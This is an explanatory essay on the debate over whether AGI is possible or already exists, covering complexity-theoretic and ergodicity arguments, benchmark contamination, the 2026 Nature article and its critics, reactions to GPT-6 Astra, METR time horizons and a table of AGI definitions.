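Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. To make the task as easy as they can, they give Ingenia data with no errors or bias and allow any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that would do the job exists.

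They call the task "AI-by-Learning". Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a source, $\mathcal{D}$, and must find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed limit $K$, that meets this standard:

$$\text{chance that }A(s)\text{ is in }B_s\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

- $s$ is a situation, written as a string of $n$ bits, and $A(s)$ is what the program does in it.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might show in situation $s$.
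- $|B_s|/|B|$ is therefore the chance of doing something human-like by picking a behaviour at random.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n$ or $1/n^3$.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of ten in each situation. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is $1/n$, Ingenia's program has to succeed only 2% of the time, and nobody would call such a program AGI. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find one reliably, as long as its chance of doing so doesn't shrink too fast either.

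Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. Their reason is that the task is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The result depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that no such method exists, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong.

NP-hardness is also a claim about a problem's hardest cases. Exam timetabling is NP-complete, yet universities produce timetables every year because the cases they face are not the hardest possible.

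### The proof

The proof is a reduction from another problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance", which has no special connection with human thought. You can draw examples from a source that produces strings of $n$ bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program, no longer than a limit $k$, predicts every label correctly.
2. No program that short predicts the labels any better than tossing a coin, apart from a negligible margin.

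The task is to decide which case holds. In the second case, the margin is $1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where $n$ is the length of the strings in bits and $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and the strings are 10,000 bits long, the margin is $1/2^{100}$, which is far too small to notice.

The two cases could hardly be more different, but they can be very hard to tell apart. A short program may produce the labels by scrambling each string so thoroughly that they look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program. Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, settled a long-standing question by proving that this kind of learning is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues build on that result. Their argument has five steps:

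1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, set the limit $K$ equal to $k$, and let M learn from the examples.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
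5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so it solves Perfect-vs-Chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M can't exist.

The repetition in step 3 deals with M's unreliability. If M finds a good program only 1% of the time, the chance that it fails 500 times in a row is less than 1%. In the second case there is no good program to find, so repetition does no harm.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that AGI can't be inevitable in the near future, and that anything companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because a quick way to make the pieces and put them together would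 be a quick way to make the whole.

### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary source

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from whatever source a Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains. A method that learned human behaviour very well might learn nothing from scrambled labels. In that case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and its existence wouldn't contradict anything.

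The slip is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter, $\mathcal{D}$, for both sources. In the main text, it stands for what people do in different situations. In the appendix, as Guerzhoy points out, M has to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but it is no longer about people. It shows that no fast method can learn everything a short program can produce, and computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

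Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. Learning methods can use this order. For example, engineers design convolutional neural networks to look for the same small patterns all over an image, which works well for photographs but would be useless for scrambled strings. Legg, Hutter and Chollet made the same point in reply to the no-free-lunch theorems.

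Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things engineers have already done. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network learned to classify them well. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being about human behaviour, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout and conclude that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet.

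Guerzhoy's second example is the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy however large the image is, but by the proof's reasoning it would be intractable too. The example avoids an objection that a defender might raise about ImageNet, which is that ImageNet is a fixed set of small pictures, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

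Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard. This doesn't follow, because they also made Ingenia's task harder by requiring the method to work on every source. Guerzhoy concludes that they haven't established a minimum difficulty for the real task.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and used only once. A machine that never sees the key can't learn to predict the encrypted text, but neither could another person without the key, so this failure wouldn't make the machine any less human-like. People also usually need pen and paper for long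 calculations, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human behaviour, not that they can. A correct proof would need a mathematical description of what people do, and we don't have one.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from natural history. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P equals NP, which would make the theorem's assumption false. This is a good reply to the broad claim that creating human-like minds is intractable by any means. It is less relevant to Ingenia's method, since evolution didn't produce people by copying examples of human behaviour.

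### What van Rooij and Guest say now

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the theorem's authors, later repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij says that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend. The two softened some of their wording before publication. For example, a draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition in any reliable way, and they changed "possibly" to "realistically".

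The article doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection, but van Rooij has stressed that the proof uses only sources that a computer can sample from quickly, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little. A program can quickly produce labels with a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that nobody knows how to reverse, and no one has shown that people behave like such a function.

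Van Rooij and Guest also accept that a machine may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem rules out only human-level performance across all areas. That distinction would explain why ImageNet was learnable, but the theorem can't support it, because nothing in the theorem measures how many areas a task covers. The situations are strings of bits, and the proof is the same whether they describe the whole of human life or the brightness of a picture.

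### Landgrebe and Smith on ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the kind of world people live in, not from how long learning takes. They made the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 and again in 2025, and defended it in their October 2026 paper. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour can be described by equations, from complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They regard both the human brain and its environment as complex systems.

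In their view, such systems can't be modelled adequately because they are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{X_1+X_2+\dots+X_n}{n}=E[X]$$

The left side is the long-run average of some quantity $X$, measured repeatedly in a single history. The right side is its average over all possible histories. The average will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls a fair die 6,000 times or 6,000 people roll one once each.

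Now imagine a factory that makes faulty dice, each of which always lands on one number. One sixth of them always show 1, one sixth always show 2, and so on. The average over many dice is still 3.5, but a die that shows 2 today will show 2 forever. Rolling these dice is not an ergodic process. Formally, a system is ergodic if we can't divide it into regions that it never moves between, and the faulty dice have six such regions.

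Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to grow your wealth by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is a factor of the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

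| Rounds played | Average wealth | Median player's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. Someone who looked only at the average would badly misjudge their own chances.

### From ergodicity to "no adequate model"

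The argument from here to the impossibility of AGI goes roughly as follows:

1. People and their environments are complex systems, so they produce non-ergodic behaviour.
2. Data from the past are therefore not a fair sample of what a machine will meet later. This difference between training data and later situations is called distribution shift.
3. Engineers estimate how well a model will do by measuring its average error on examples. The estimate is reliable only if the later situations come from the same distribution as the examples.
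4. A low error in training and testing therefore guarantees nothing about performance in the real world.
5. Nobody can write down equations for a complex system as a whole, so there is no other way to get an adequate model.
6. Computers can only run models, so no computer can have general intelligence.

Steps 3 and 4 are standard statistics, and engineers worry about them a lot. For example, a self-driving car trained only on data from Californian summers may do badly in snow, even if it scored well in testing.

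Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, however, because a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. A learner that watched a few hundred rounds of the gamble could work out both factors and their probabilities. The faulty dice are even easier to learn. A learner that had seen many of them rolled several times would discover that it only needs to look at the first roll, and it would then predict every later roll correctly, even for a die it had never seen.

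Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this, saying that the gamble is only a simple illustration and that real complex systems lack its regularity, by which they mean recurring patterns. But on that argument, the lack of recurring patterns makes learning impossible, not the lack of ergodicity, so they would have to show that human life has too few patterns to learn from. Human life clearly has many, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe LLMs as workable partial models of language that get syntax mostly right.

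### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Some of their opponents rely on a theorem about neural networks. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of artificial neurons between its input and output is a universal approximator. If the layer is wide enough, the network can match any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. (A function is continuous if its output never jumps when the input changes slightly.) If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, then some network can represent it.

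Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only a bounded range of inputs, so a network that matches a city's heating demand between −20 and 40 degrees may be badly wrong at 50. It also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that human behaviour is one.

The first two objections are correct and are enough to show that the theorem doesn't prove AGI is possible. The third is weaker. If someone answers the same question differently on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday, we can include Monday's events in the input. The answer can then change even though the function stays fixed. This is how an LLM can respond to the same words differently at different points in a conversation.

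Other opponents appeal to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment.

That is true, but the original brain doesn't contain such a model either. A perfect simulation of a good doctor's brain, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would treat patients as well as the doctor does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and don't think anything non-physical helps the doctor. Their case against simulation therefore depends on the practical difficulty of building one, which is serious but doesn't make it mathematically impossible.

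### Are the benchmark scores real?

Another reply is that machines already do many of these things, as their benchmark scores show. Landgrebe and Smith answer that many scores are unreliable, mainly because of contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the model's training data, so it partly measures what the model remembers.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a replacement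 designed to limit the chance that models had trained on the test problems, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge its problems were also harder.

Contamination affects other kinds of test too. When researchers hid the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all cases. Another problem is that when researchers use one LLM to mark another's answers, the marker tends to favour longer ones. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

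These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old public test. But some of the flaws make models look worse than they are. The SWE-bench audit, for example, found faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Contamination also can't explain success on work that nobody had done before.

Landgrebe and Smith write that flaws in benchmarks don't prove that AGI is impossible, because a faulty test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. By their own account, then, the case for impossibility depends entirely on the argument about complex systems.

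### Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing

Even if machines keep meeting situations unlike their training data, this only means that their success isn't guaranteed. Someone who moves to a foreign country has no guarantee that what they learned at home will work there, but they usually manage. To prove that machines must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing useful carries over from old situations to new ones.

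Brains are an obvious problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A brain has learned from a limited past and has to act in the same open environment. Landgrebe and Smith agree that it copes, and even define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Either the brain has a good enough model of its environment, in which case such models are possible, or it copes without one, in which case a machine might not need one either. They can reply that we don't know how the brain does it and may never find out. That wouldn't prove a machine can't do it, since engineers have sometimes built things that work before anyone could explain why.

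The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar objection to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. They say that inexact predictions are not enough for complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport asks whether people ever meet this standard. Human drivers have accidents, and a car that had fewer serious ones would be an improvement even if it were far from perfect.

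Rapaport also finds a missing premise. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they don't show that nobody will ever invent another type, which they would need to do to conclude that AGI is impossible. Rapaport adds that they define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model predictively, which builds the conclusion into the definition. The complex-systems experts they cite seem to disagree with them, since those experts describe such systems as "algorithmic".

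The October 2026 paper makes a prediction we can check. Landgrebe and Smith expect tests with unpublished, constantly renewed material to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and parts of words that an LLM reads and writes. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost all long messages users type are new sequences of tokens, and LLMs answer most of them sensibly.

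The prediction is more interesting if it concerns unfamiliar kinds of problem. Landgrebe and Smith say that the failure is already obvious, citing Shojaee and colleagues' *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), but that paper tested older models. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's training data cannot have contained a correct proof, because nobody had found one.

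Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules, which makes them logic systems rather than complex ones. The distinction is reasonable, but it would mean that machines can deal with a great deal of new material, and that the prediction applies only to messier work, where the evidence is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, none of which required it to deal with a client. Andrew Ng's proposed test, in which a judge trains the machine on the job, would be closer to the open-ended situations that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

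## Has AGI already been built?

Some researchers think AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the best-known case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The four, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, concluded that the LLMs of the time were generally intelligent by any reasonable standard.

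### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the mental tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, they think such a system doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master every subject, which no human has done. They also don't think it has to work the way a brain does or surpass people, which would make it superintelligent.

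The argument itself is an inference to the best explanation, meaning that we accept whatever hypothesis best accounts for what we observe. Suppose a new colleague solves an unfamiliar problem at work, explains the solution clearly and then gives you good advice about a broken boiler. You conclude that she is intelligent without examining her brain. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines in the same way. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

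They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes winning gold medals at international olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February they thought the best LLMs had reached the first two levels, and pointed out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Their case is stronger now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

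But the inference is more reliable for people than for machines. Everyone we have met who could do PhD-level physics could also remember yesterday's conversation. LLMs have uneven abilities, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls "strange intelligence", so we have to test them directly for many abilities that we could take for granted in a person.

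### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, including that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail at truly new problems. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, defended a version of this objection, saying that LLMs can interpolate between examples but can't extrapolate beyond them.

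Another commenter replied that this distinction breaks down when the data have many dimensions. Suppose a system has seen 100 examples, each described by one number. The next example has a 98% chance of falling between the lowest and highest seen. If each example has 1,000 unrelated numbers, the chance that all of them fall within the ranges seen is about one in 500 million. Almost everything an LLM reads is therefore outside the range of its training examples in some respect. The objection needs a clearer account of what counts as new, and it has to allow for a proof that nobody had found before.

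Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. In the comments on Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it anthropocentric bias to require what humans do with their bodies. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a hand is not a mental task. That is plausible for grip strength, but less so for working out how to clear a crowded table.

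They concede that LLMs don't form independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately whenever someone asks. Conner thinks general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals in new situations and adapt while pursuing them. An oracle that only answers questions would be a poor match for a human worker, who notices problems nobody has asked about. But Conner's objection is weaker against AI agents. In ARC-AGI-3, agents have to discover the goal of each game themselves, although someone else decided that they should play.

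The reply to the objection that LLMs "hallucinate", or tend to state falsehoods confidently, is that people also have false memories and biases. This shows that errors alone don't rule out intelligence. However, another Daily Nous commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are likely to be wrong. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 2025 experiment that gives some evidence of a difference between people and LLMs here. Both rated the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Newer models may do better.

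LLMs also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This argument holds if intelligence is what a system can do now, but not if it is how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet defines it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, takes a similar view in Musser's article, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and still learn better.

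### Is only one of them a black box?

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature* in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as black boxes that we can judge by their outputs. We don't fully understand how minds work, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically optimising next-token prediction. On this view, that mechanism already explains what LLMs do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the machine's behaviour.

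No computer could meet this standard, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is not impossible in principle. The standard would also imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists eventually explained everything we do in terms of neurons, and we would not accept that conclusion. An explanation in terms of parts and one in terms of abilities can both be true, as when we say of a chess computer that "the transistors switched" and "it found a checkmate".

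Knowing how engineers trained a network also doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers can inspect every number in an LLM, but they are still working out what most of them do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from a similar starting point. Maudlin argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence, including how the thing being explained came about. In his example, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Engineers trained LLMs on human writing, so human-sounding answers from an LLM are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from an alien.

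That is a good reason to discount fluent conversation, but a much weaker reason to discount a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, because there was no human solution to imitate. Maudlin also argues that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. But an LLM can't be such a table. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and no computer could store an answer to each. Maudlin replies that his point about the table is conceptual, and that LLMs show an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so big. The second claim assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

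Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that we must settle what intelligence is before asking how we could detect it. As with the Chinese room, someone could agree with Feser about minds and still think that AGI, defined by ability, has arrived.

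### Test scores and real work

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*, arguing that strong benchmark results don't show the flexibility and reliability that AGI requires. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles a test, and those models may then do badly when conditions change slightly. Bakshi similarly argues that rising scores can't establish general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover everything it requires.

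Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that current systems lack lasting goals, have trouble with long tasks, and depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work. They also discount the first AI solutions to open mathematical problems, some of which were open mainly because few people had tried them. This objection was fair when they wrote, but it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove. Dependence on people is still a limitation.

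Their economic evidence is harder to interpret. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. A firm may get little from a capable system because its staff haven't reorganised their work around it, so slow returns don't show that the system lacks general intelligence.

They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and say others have weakened the term by defining it economically. The history doesn't support the second complaint, because when Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, he defined it partly by the industrial and military work such systems could do.

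### September 2026

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would come to see the LLMs of the time as the first examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though modern computers are vastly better. They thought the models were already general and only needed to improve in quality.

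OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel that we were "now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought that a model would cross most people's threshold for AGI at about this time, but that it might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. This is partly a prediction about what people will agree to call AGI.

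Four days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already announced this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and another 400,000 were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He may still be right, but his opinion adds little to the evidence.

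Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". ARC Prize, whose test provided Astra's most striking result, said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, and such a gap would refute a claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. It wouldn't refute weaker claims, since some eight-year-olds can do things that most adults can't, such as speak Finnish. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, on the grounds that there is no stable definition to judge it against. But without a definition, we have no more reason to say that it isn't AGI than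 that it is.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is weaker criticism than it sounds, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI, though he didn't say that Astra could.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of AGI that researchers had proposed. It concluded that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed tests. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, for example, it could cite only earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

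Astra's scores varied widely. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can use ordinary computer programs. It got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves using typed commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks.

We can't tell from these percentages where Astra did better or worse than people without people's scores on the same tests, because the tests differ in difficulty. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, but the questions come from experts in so many fields that no individual could come close to that score. A competent office worker, however, might score far above 41% on routine business tasks.

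The AGI Society also included a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It consists of ten tasks, which they published in December 2024 as the terms of a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the test when he rejected Huang's claim.

Many educated people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and explaining the characters' motives. Others need professional skill, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, or producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Another is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little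 or no human help.

A system that did the other seven would still need to do one of these three to pass, so almost every human would fail. Chen and colleagues complain about this kind of double standard. The test is still useful because a system that passed would be very hard to dismiss as narrow. But failing doesn't show that a system is less general than a person.

Models have made clear progress on some of the tasks. OpenAI used Astra to put its proof about the equations of fluid flow into a form that a computer could check, and Astra quickly learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is arguably as important as many Nobel-winning discoveries, although a mathematician guided the approach. But nobody has shown that a model can do eight of the ten.

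### How reliable are the models on long tasks?

Many of the objections depend on whether models can work for a long time without going wrong. METR measures this with "time horizons". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks, and said horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

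The horizon is much shorter if we demand more than 50% success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% but only about 15 minutes at 80%. If the curve for today's models has the same shape, a 27-hour horizon would shrink like this:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
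| 80% | 7 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 85 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The lower rows are rough, because the shape may have changed and a few faulty tasks can greatly affect estimates near 100%. But they help explain how the same model can produce impressive work and still be unsafe to leave in charge of a payroll.

Reliability matters less when failures are easy to detect. A model that succeeds half the time has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, and if a computer can check the answers, it can pick out a correct one. Without such a check, the user has to find the mistakes or accept them.

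People aren't perfectly reliable either, and METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A 50% success rate on a task that takes 27 hours could therefore be good by human standards. The bigger limitation is that most of these tasks are software work with checkable answers, so we can't assume the same time horizons apply to managing a school or negotiating a sale.

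### One model, or everything a company runs?

Anyone who claims that AGI exists should also specify which system they mean. One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that LLMs can't be intelligent because there is no natural "it" to have the intelligence. Companies decide where one model ends and the next begins, and nothing physical separates your conversation with a model from someone else's. This might matter for deciding whether a machine has rights, but it is less of a problem for measuring ability, because we can specify a model version and the software around it and test them together.

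We could test the model with as little software as possible, but it would lack things that users normally have. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, is much lower with the standard harness. Brockman told Stratechery that, as long as a system can learn and adapt, he considers it a detail whether its memory is inside the network or in a "scratchpad" where it writes notes. But the harness should stay the same for every task, because if engineers write new software for each one, some of the generality comes from the engineers.

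Judging all of a company's systems together would be too generous. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came from an unreleased model that was more capable than Astra, and the AGI Society rightly says that we can't credit Astra with it. Judging systems together would also let a collection of narrow programs count as AGI, as would a literal reading of OpenAI's charter.

A reasonable rule is to count anything the system can call on by itself as part of the system. A chess program counts if an LLM recognises that it needs the program, runs it and uses the result, but not if an employee has to choose the program. The rule also allows large teams of agents, like the 10,000 that found the proof about fluid flow, but it is then fair to compare them with a large team of people.

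### Verdicts by definition

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has observed that a distant target can give a clear direction but become vague as you approach it. When Deep Blue was the most famous AI, nobody needed an exact definition to see that a machine that could also hold a conversation would be closer to AGI. The definitions matter now because the best systems satisfy some of them and not others. Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

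The table applies the main definitions to the best public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with the software that normally comes with them.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's five-minute game | Met | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games in 2025 |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks | Met | They thought the LLMs of 2023 already qualified |
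| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | Met | Models do expert-level work in many fields, and the definition allows errors and gaps |
| Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Met | The researchers gave chatbots this rating in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Untested | There is no agreed set of tasks, or agreed share that counts as "most" |
| Ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, but the researchers had published no newer scores by August 2026 |
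| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Untested | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no pass mark |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Untested | Models learn new games efficiently, but the tests leave out what they learned in training |
| Goertzel's definition, which includes self-understanding | Untested | There is no agreed test of self-understanding |
| Gubrud's definition: usable in practically any operation that needs a human mind | Not met | Models still need supervision on much long or open-ended work |
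| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not met | The best agent failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects, which exclude physical work |
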